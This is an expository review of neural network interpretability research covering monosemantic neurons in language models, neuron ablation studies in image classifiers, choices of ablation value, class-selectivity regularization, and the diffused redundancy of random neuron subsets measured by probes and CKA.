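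In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that made neurons seem hard to interpret. In a small language model studied at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

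Another approach is to keep the neuron and give it several descriptions, as Kopf and colleagues did in 2025 with a framework called PRISM. It collects texts that strongly activate a neuron or a learned feature, groups them by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. A neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects can then get two precise descriptions instead of the single vague or incomplete one that a single-label method would give it. Several descriptions don't prove that there are several concepts, because any set of texts can be split into groups. PRISM also scores how different the descriptions are.

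### The return to neurons in 2026

In 2026 several groups reported that neurons in language models were much better units of analysis than earlier results had suggested. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a model produces an answer.

In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 open-source transcoders with the neurons they imitate in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Transcoder features and neurons each have an input direction that activates them and an output direction that they add to the result. The paper calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron (1 means the same direction and 0 means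 perpendicular).

In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model tested, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the late layers of the largest, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations. Their share of the dictionary grew partly because the larger models had more neurons while the dictionaries stayed the same size. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

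Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 9% of the other features. This suggests that much of the rest of a dictionary depends on the random starting point. But in dictionaries of about a million features, slightly more than half of the features that recurred were not neuron features, so transcoders also find stable features other than neurons.

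A neuron and its feature can match closely in direction but respond to different inputs. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. In another test, a judge tried to tell a unit's activating examples apart from those of other units. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the examples came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole range. The transcoder may therefore be picking out the cleaner part of what a neuron does.

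Transcoders also had a clear advantage over neurons on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best single transcoder feature and the best single neuron, then checked whether the text that activated each one most contained the phrase. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and close to 0% for neurons, even though the neurons had scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 at separating texts with the phrase from texts without it. The high score shows only that a neuron's activation was useful in that comparison, so it isn't evidence of a neuron for the phrase.

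Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, made the broadest case for neurons in an essay published on October 15, 2026. Neurons in many recent language models can be strongly positive or negative, so researchers often treat the two signs as separate units, called poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

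The essay also reinterprets the most famous polysemantic neuron, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes have the opposite effect. "Cats and cars" would not have predicted these responses, which is a good reason to prefer the new description. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on October 30 made clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. It would look as polysemantic as before if the list of concepts included cats and cars but not V shapes.

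Cammarata's general explanation is that a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who didn't know this history could easily call the neuron polysemantic. Counting a chain of associations as one function makes the 90% figure easier to reach, and Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (not the Nanda of the diffused redundancy paper) objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

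The newsletter post *I Can See Everything* points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is also not a like-for-like comparison. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have just one main meaning. That is still a very large change for the same model, though the tools and the standard of judgment also changed.

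Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with a more technical Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each piece of text. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these roles into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

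Tigges and colleagues also tested their written descriptions of neurons. A judge given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because a description could omit a rare type of activating passage and still do well.

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text to keep their error from rising by more than the same 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell with size, from 37.9% of neurons in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction would involve considering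 more neurons.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether neurons are judged by their inputs or their outputs. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so its output can change only in size and sign. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by these outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text should name John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it should name the author of the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has the same function in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This supports describing neurons by what they contribute, but predicting when a neuron will be active still requires accounting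 for its unrelated inputs.

Superposition could also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons of a well-trained model. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This is plausible in GPT-2 XL, where 307,200 neurons write to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If Linsefors is right, the toy models describe the residual stream better than the neurons, and a good label for a neuron would not be evidence against superposition in the vectors that people use as embeddings.

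Even if nearly every neuron has a single function, many neurons can still represent the same concept. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. The larger network's neurons are more specialized, but more of them represent the concept "car". Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a language model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact.

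## What happens when single neurons are removed

If several neurons represent the same concept, a network may still work without any one of them. The direct test is to remove a neuron and see what the network then gets wrong. In 2018 two groups did this with image classifiers. Their measurements were compatible, but they interpreted them differently. One group concluded that neurons with a clear meaning are no more important than the rest, and the other concluded that they are crucial for particular classes.

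### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from three networks: a small one with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They fixed one neuron at zero and measured how much the error on test images increased. They compared this increase with the neuron's class selectivity index, which is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class.

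Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective neurons did not generally do more damage, as it would if networks relied mainly on those neurons. They compared selectivity with damage using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the MNIST network the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost none of the damage. In the CIFAR10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons also did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They repeated the analysis with mutual information and got similar results.

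In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, on DeepMind's website, Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed this up by saying that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing neurons. Morcos and colleagues were more cautious in the research paper. They had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels, and left open whether the result would hold for features.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that memorize their training data depend more on individual neurons. To force a network to memorize, they shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a frog might have the label "truck". When they removed neurons in random order, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images sooner than those trained on true labels. Even without shuffling, among 200 CIFAR10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new images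 withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. They reason that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to remove something the network uses. Because these experiments removed larger and larger groups of neurons, they mainly measure how much of a network is spare, and only indirectly how much any one neuron matters.

The amount of redundancy also depends on the training method. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. A memorizing network could compensate by copying its information to a few other neurons, but dropout would not push it to make more copies than it needs. Results from MNIST networks trained with 10% to 30% dropout roughly fit this explanation. Whether or not their labels were random, the networks lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the share switched off during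 training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou and colleagues replied a few months later by testing networks with many more classes than MNIST or CIFAR10 and measuring accuracy on each class separately. One was an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a neuron that responds to beds from its last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the neurons in the layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, though none of them changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

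The damage is hard to see in the average over 365 equally common classes. A fall of 0.2 points in the mean is a total of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points across all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. The other 363 classes lose the remaining 35 points, or about 0.1 points each on average. Rounding in the two accuracies makes the total uncertain but doesn't change the general picture. A few classes improve slightly after a removal, which offsets some of the damage to others in the mean.

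Zhou and colleagues reproduced both results in the same network. Removing a more selective neuron tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Overall accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants to shrink a network without making it less accurate. But if a neuron encodes beds, removing it should reduce accuracy only on classes where beds matter, so accuracy on individual classes is a better test of whether it does.

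Even so, a class rarely depends on one neuron. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one after another, always choosing the one whose removal would reduce that class's accuracy most. Removing the first five lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Since the average class started at about 50% accuracy, removing five neurons eliminated a little over half of it, while the remaining neurons still supported the rest.

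### Could the largest drop be an accident?

Judging a neuron by its worst-affected class is statistically misleading. Each removal produces 365 changes in accuracy, one per class, and picking the largest drop will make almost any neuron look important to some class. Even a removal with no systematic effect will change some answers, and some class will lose accuracy by chance.

To estimate how large a drop chance could produce, suppose a removal changes the answers for 5% of a class's images from right to wrong and for another 5% from wrong to right. Places has 200 test images per class, so about 10 answers change in each direction. The standard deviation of the net change is about √20, or 4.5 answers, which is 2.2 percentage points. The largest of 365 such changes is typically about three standard deviations, or between 6 and 7 points. With 10% changing in each direction, it would be about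 9 points. The drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to have arisen this way. The finding that, for over half of the neurons, removal lowers some class's accuracy by more than 10 points is less secure, because the size of chance drops depends on how many answers a typical removal changes.

The problem is worse for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each. With the same 5% of random changes in each direction, the largest drop in accuracy for any class would typically be about 14 points.

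The best safeguard in the 2018 reply is a comparison with random directions. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated the result back. For each random direction, as for each neuron, they then found the worst-affected of the 365 classes, using the same images. The largest drops were smaller for random directions than for neurons in both AlexNet and ResNet18, so part of the effect must come from the neurons themselves. The comparison is imperfect because removing a random direction slightly changes the activation of every neuron in the layer, and may change a different number of the network's answers than removing a single neuron does.

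Removing the bed neuron hurt classification of youth hostels and bedrooms, and removing the waterfall neuron hurt classification of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. If the damage were due to chance, the affected classes would be unrelated. These examples could be hand-picked, but Zhou and colleagues also ran a systematic test. They trained a simple classifier on neurons from three AlexNets to predict which class a neuron's removal would hurt most, based on the neuron's match with labeled concepts. On neurons from two other AlexNets, it was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Some of this success could come from classes that are fragile whichever neuron is removed, but it would be very hard to explain if the worst-affected class were mostly a matter of chance.

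Zhou and colleagues chose the five neurons behind the 28-point figure because removing them did damage. This favors neurons whose removal happened to do more damage on the test images, which biases the comparison with random neurons. Choosing the neurons on one set of images and measuring the damage on another avoids this problem, and Bau and colleagues did so in their 2020 study of VGG-16. They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer on the training images and measured the effect of removing them on held-out images. They measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others, for which guessing gives 50%.

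For "ski resort", the four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept only the top 20, the network still identified ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy, but it could do little else. Other classes showed a similar pattern: on average, removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. This is strong evidence that a class depends on a small part of the layer. But a group of 20 neurons can be necessary even if no single neuron in it is, so these results don't show that a class depends on any individual neuron.

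### What to put in the neuron's place

To ablate a neuron, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its activation. Zero is a very unusual value for some neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is always about 9, whatever the picture shows. It carries no information about the picture, but the later layers have adjusted to the 9 during training. Setting the neuron to zero could disrupt every answer and make the neuron look essential, while setting it to its mean would change almost nothing.

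For a neuron that is usually inactive, the mean is a less typical value than zero. If the bed neuron is at 10 for a tenth of all photographs and at 0 for the rest, its mean is 1. Fixing it at 1 gives the network a weak signal of a bed in every photograph. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, setting neurons to their means did more damage than setting them to zero.

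In transformers, setting a component's output to zero usually disrupts the model more than setting it to its mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a likely reason. All components read from and write to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can give later, relevant components inputs unlike any they normally get. Using the mean preserves what the component contributes on most inputs.

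Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation does harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the input look like a different one or produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows what the component contributed. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

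$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

*M*(*x*) is the network's normal output for input *x*, *M<sub>a</sub>*(*x*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so fixing the component at any constant removes the same amount of information. If fixing it at zero does more damage than fixing it at *a*\*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

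The test used GPT-2 small, a language model, and sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the importance suggested by the zero and mean replacements therefore came from the replacement value. The components were entire MLP blocks and attention heads (which move information between words), so the percentages may be quite different for single neurons.

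Zhou et al. and Bau et al. both set the removed neurons to zero. Their networks use ReLUs, so the later layers also receive zeros in normal operation. But a zero from a bed neuron indicates that there is no bed. Ablating that neuron therefore gives the later layers evidence that a bedroom photograph has no bed in it, which is worse than giving them no evidence either way. The 15-point drop for bedrooms may therefore overstate how useful the neuron's information was.

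### Neurons that can replace one another

Removing one neuron at a time can also understate what neurons do, because one neuron may cover for another. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such cases by removing pairs. With *D<sub>i</sub>* for the damage from removing neuron *i* and *D<sub>ij</sub>* for the damage from removing both *i* and *j*, the quantity of interest is

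$$S_{ij} = D_{ij} - (D_i + D_j)$$

If the two neurons contribute independently, *S<sub>ij</sub>* is about zero. If each can cover for the other, it is positive.

The network had only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and recognized 94.6% of MNIST digits. Removing single neurons had very uneven effects. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and affected several digits, while removing another lowered it by 1.4 points. Removing a third lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, so that neuron was easy to interpret but not especially important overall. For some pairs, removing both neurons did more damage than the two single removals added together. With one pair, the network still recognized more than half of the sixes after losing either neuron, but misclassified them after losing both.

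Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. The result does show that removing neurons one at a time misses some effects, but it doesn't prove that the two neurons encode the same concept. In the earlier bedroom example, the network can lose either the bed neuron or the pillow neuron and still recognize the bedroom, but losing both lowers the score from 20 to 5, below the threshold of 8. *S<sub>ij</sub>* is therefore positive even though one neuron responds only to beds and the other only to pillows.

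*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) points out that testing every combination of neurons quickly becomes impossible. Twenty neurons form 190 pairs. The 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's penultimate layer form about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three.

A method that takes less computation is to rank the neurons and remove them cumulatively, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, did this with fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. In the last hidden layer of a CIFAR10 network, which had 500 neurons, they had to remove roughly the 250 most informative ones before the network could no longer classify images. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.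 Removing any one of the 250 would therefore barely change performance, even though the network needs some of them.

They offer another explanation for the weak link between selectivity and importance. Later layers tend to have more selective neurons, but they also tend to be more redundant, so removing each neuron does less damage. Mixing layers can then reverse the relationship. For example, suppose an early layer has three neurons with selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them individually lowers performance by 5, 6 and 7 points. A late layer has neurons with selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers performance by 1, 2 and 3 points. The more selective neurons matter more within each layer, but across all six neurons, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.54. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups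 disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. When Amjad and colleagues analyzed layers separately, selective and informative neurons generally mattered more, at least in networks with ReLUs.

This probably explains only part of the result from Morcos and colleagues, because they also looked at layers separately. In their CIFAR10 network, selectivity and importance were negatively related within early layers and unrelated within later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks trained that way.

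Ranking neurons one by one can also miss neurons that are informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two neurons that are each on or off. If the class is A when exactly one of them is on and B otherwise, each neuron alone may be unrelated to the class, but together they determine it. Both neurons would then have low selectivity scores, yet removing either would leave the network no better than chance at telling A from B.

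A network can also recover from much heavier damage if it gets more training. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 25% of the neurons from one layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and retrained it after each round. They did this with the two layers where removals had hurt most. With about 80% of a layer's neurons gone, the network recovered to within 4 points of its original top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among its top five guesses). But this experiment measures what the remaining neurons can support after retraining, which may be more than they supported before.

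### Do networks need selective neurons at all?

An ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that it learned to use. It can't show whether the network could have learned to manage without such neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

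where μ<sub>SI</sub> is the average class selectivity index of the network's neurons, leaving out the output layer. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy near its original level. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Even small increases in selectivity reduced accuracy, and the strongest push toward higher selectivity lowered the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

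The penalty might move selectivity from single neurons to weighted sums of neurons instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums with the highest possible selectivity. These became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity stayed about the same. So the penalty reduced selectivity in most layers, but in those two it may only have moved class information from single neurons to weighted sums.

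These experiments are good evidence that convolutional networks don't need neurons devoted to single classes, but weaker evidence about neurons devoted to concepts. A neuron that responds only to wheels would respond to cars, buses, bicycles and many other classes, so its class selectivity may be modest. The index values also show that the ordinary networks had few single-class neurons to begin with. An index of 0.35 means that the average activation for the other classes is 48% of the activation for the class that activates the neuron most, and an index of 0.22 means that it is 64%.

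Selective neurons may be more useful during training than afterwards. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet50 through 90 epochs on ImageNet (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell back over the next few in all but the last of the network's four main blocks. Removing selective neurons from the earlier blocks did more damage in the early epochs than later.

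When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity in these earlier blocks from the start of training, the network ended up clearly less accurate, but it did almost as well as normal if they waited until after the first epoch. They suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut to the right class while the network is still nearly linear, and then remain after they are no longer needed. With a weaker penalty (α = −1), it made little difference when the suppression began, so this early selectivity looks like a useful stage of training that a network can partly do without.

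The same experiments support the original 2018 result for most of the network, but not for the last block, which produces the penultimate layer. In the first three blocks of the trained network, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last block it did more damage.

### Removal in newer models

Most of these networks are small by current standards, and larger ones may organize their neurons differently. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons that respond alike in independently trained models, using language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. In larger models, these shared neurons were more selective and more often had a single meaning, but they made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew roughly as the total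 number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about four times as many shared ones. An average over all neurons would therefore describe this selective minority less well as models grow.

Recent removal experiments mostly agree with Zhou and colleagues that damage can be specific, but many of them remove groups of neurons rather than single ones. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied vision models trained without labels. These models still developed groups of neurons selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and removing each group impaired recognition selectively. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing the circuits it identified for particular concepts in vision transformers lowered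 accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random components. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz from an audio model affected classification more than removing random neurons did, and also improved recognition of country and pop.

The cleanest test of specificity compares two answers to the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) ran this test on a transformer that solves number puzzles like Sudoku, using 1,000 unfinished boards the model had not seen in training. Each board had two cells with only one possible digit. The researchers set the neuron or neurons associated with one of these cells to their means. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the model's raw score for the other cell rose slightly. General damage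 to the network would have affected both cells. The result shows how specific a neuron can be when a task divides neatly into parts, though tasks involving photographs rarely do.

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, November 2026) reports contrary evidence from a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. In this model, 36 neurons respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise that affects such images. Singh and Krishna ran the model on a noisy image but gave these neurons the activations they would have had on a clean version. The reconstruction got slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other neurons, about 2% of the first MLP layer, recovered 44.1% of the quality lost to the noise. Random sets of 64 neurons recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

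Singh and Krishna chose the 64 neurons by estimating each one's effect on the output and tested them on new scenes, so the choice can't explain the result. The 64 neurons also mattered without noise. Setting them to their means made reconstructions of clean images worse, while doing the same to comparable sets had almost no effect. The neurons that responded most selectively to speckle were therefore not the ones the model needed to recover the scene. A noise detector is less useful to a model than a bed detector, so this doesn't undermine the finding about the bed neuron, but it shows that an accurate label for a neuron can still be a poor guide to what the network uses.

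## How well random subsets of neurons transfer in image models

Nanda and colleagues tested how well a new linear probe performs when most of a layer's neurons are removed at random. They used the penultimate layers of 30 pre-trained image models and drew five random subsets at each of many sizes.

The models included ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, VGG-16 and small vision transformers. The four downstream tasks were CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes), Flowers (102 kinds of flower) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog).

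The best-known result comes from a ResNet50 pre-trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR10, a probe using a random 20% of its neurons (about 410 of 2,048) came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. Nanda and colleagues generalize this into the diffused redundancy hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a layer's learned features are spread so widely across its neurons that many random subsets above some "critical mass" do about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks.

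Choosing the subsets at random matters because a random choice can't favor the useful neurons. If someone instead searched the layer for its 410 best neurons and found that they were enough, each concept could still have its own neuron, and the search would have found the right ones.

Five random subsets are a small sample for a claim about almost any subset. If a fifth of all subsets failed, five random ones would still all succeed about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). The claim depends more on the same pattern appearing in many models and at many subset sizes.

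### Measuring diffused redundancy

To compare models and tasks, Nanda and colleagues turn the result into a single number:

$$\mathrm{DR}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{k_\delta}{N}$$

*N* is the number of neurons in the layer, and *k<sub>δ</sub>* is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that reach, on average, at least a fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. The score is therefore the share of the layer's neurons that one can remove at random and still reach that accuracy on average.

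On CIFAR10, ResNet50 scores 0.90 with a target of 90% of full accuracy, meaning that one can discard 90% of the layer's 2,048 neurons and still reach the target with the remaining 205 or so. On Flowers, the same layer scores only 0.20, so about 1,640 neurons have to stay, eight times as many.

The CIFAR10 result alone does not show this difference. If accuracy rose in proportion to the number of neurons, reaching 90% of full accuracy would take 90% of the neurons, and the score would be 0.10. The Flowers result is not far above that, so it would be misleading to say that a small random part of the layer is about as good as the whole for this task.

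The target is also fairly lenient. If the full layer classifies 90% of the images correctly, a subset meets the target with 81%, even though its error rate is 19% instead of 10%. A stricter target requires more neurons, so a score means little unless the target is known.

### Why flowers take more neurons

Nanda and colleagues conclude that the critical mass depends on the downstream task. One likely reason is that tasks differ in how much detail they require. A probe can tell a frog from a truck by color, texture, outline or background, and many neurons will be related to at least one of these. It may need one particular detail of the petals to tell two similar flowers apart.

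Some of the redundancy in the easy case comes from the pictures themselves. According to *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), different frequency bands of CIFAR10 pictures, from coarse shapes to fine detail, share much of their information about the class, with little unique to any one band. Training does not fully remove this overlap, so many different parts of a network's intermediate features also predict the class.

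*From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied a task more like Flowers, in which an ImageNet ResNet50 was used to tell aircraft models apart. For every pair of aircraft classes, they ranked the 2,048 neurons by how useful each was for separating the two. More than 85% of the neurons were in the top ten for at least one pair. Ten classes form 45 pairs, while 102 classes form 5,151, so a task with more classes is likely to draw on more of the layer. In their transfer tests, redundancy weakened as they added classes. Those tests used very few labeled images per class and kept the best neurons instead of random ones, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

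But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues also tried random subsets on ImageNet itself, which has 1,000 classes, and on Places, which has 365, and probes still did well with very few neurons. They also used ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes, on which classifiers usually do worse. The gap in accuracy between the old and new photographs stayed about the same as they dropped neurons.

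Another possible reason is the way Nanda and colleagues trained the probes. The standard training set for Flowers has only 1,020 photographs, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR10. They trained each probe for 50 passes through the data in batches of 256 images, which makes about 9,800 updates for CIFAR10 but only about 200 for Flowers if they used the standard training set. Such short training puts small subsets at a disadvantage, because each update changes a probe's scores by an amount roughly proportional to the number of neurons it receives. A probe with a tenth of the neurons learns about a tenth as fast. Some of the small subsets may have done badly on Flowers because training stopped too early, even though they contained the necessary information. Training those probes until they stopped improving would show how much of the difference is due to short training.

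### Comparing a part of the layer with the whole

Nanda and colleagues also compared random subsets with the full layer without using a downstream task. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced to compare representations from different networks. CKA is high when images that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other.

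Let *Y* and *Z* be two tables of activations for the same images, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each neuron's mean, one computes the product of every pair of rows, which gives a table of similarities between images for each representation. CKA then compares the two tables:

$$K = YY^\top, \qquad L = ZZ^\top, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(Y,Z) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

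The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two representations don't need the same number of neurons, so *Y* can be a random part of *Z*. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by the same number doesn't change the result.

By this measure too, random subsets above a certain size were very similar to the whole layer. But this is an easier test than transfer, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has two independent directions. One reflects the background of the photograph and has ten times the variance of the other, which reflects the shape of the petals. If a subset loses the second direction entirely, its CKA with the whole layer is still 10/√101, or about 0.995, but a probe trained on it could not separate two flowers by their petals.

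Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this problem in BERT, a language model. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those that varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a bigger difference from the original layer than it shows between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

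One can also estimate how high CKA should be for a random subset. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, worked out how much CKA falls when one sees only some of the neurons. If all neurons vary equally and the full layer is very large, their formula for a random subset of *k* neurons reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\gamma - 1)/k}}$$

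where γ is the effective number of dimensions, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. On photographs of aircraft, Zhang and colleagues found that the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet50 had an effective dimension of only about 86, by a related measure. With γ = 86, a random 410 neurons should have a CKA of about 0.91 with the whole layer. This figure doesn't depend on whether those 410 neurons can tell one aircraft from another. A high CKA is what one would expect from any fairly large random sample of a layer like this.

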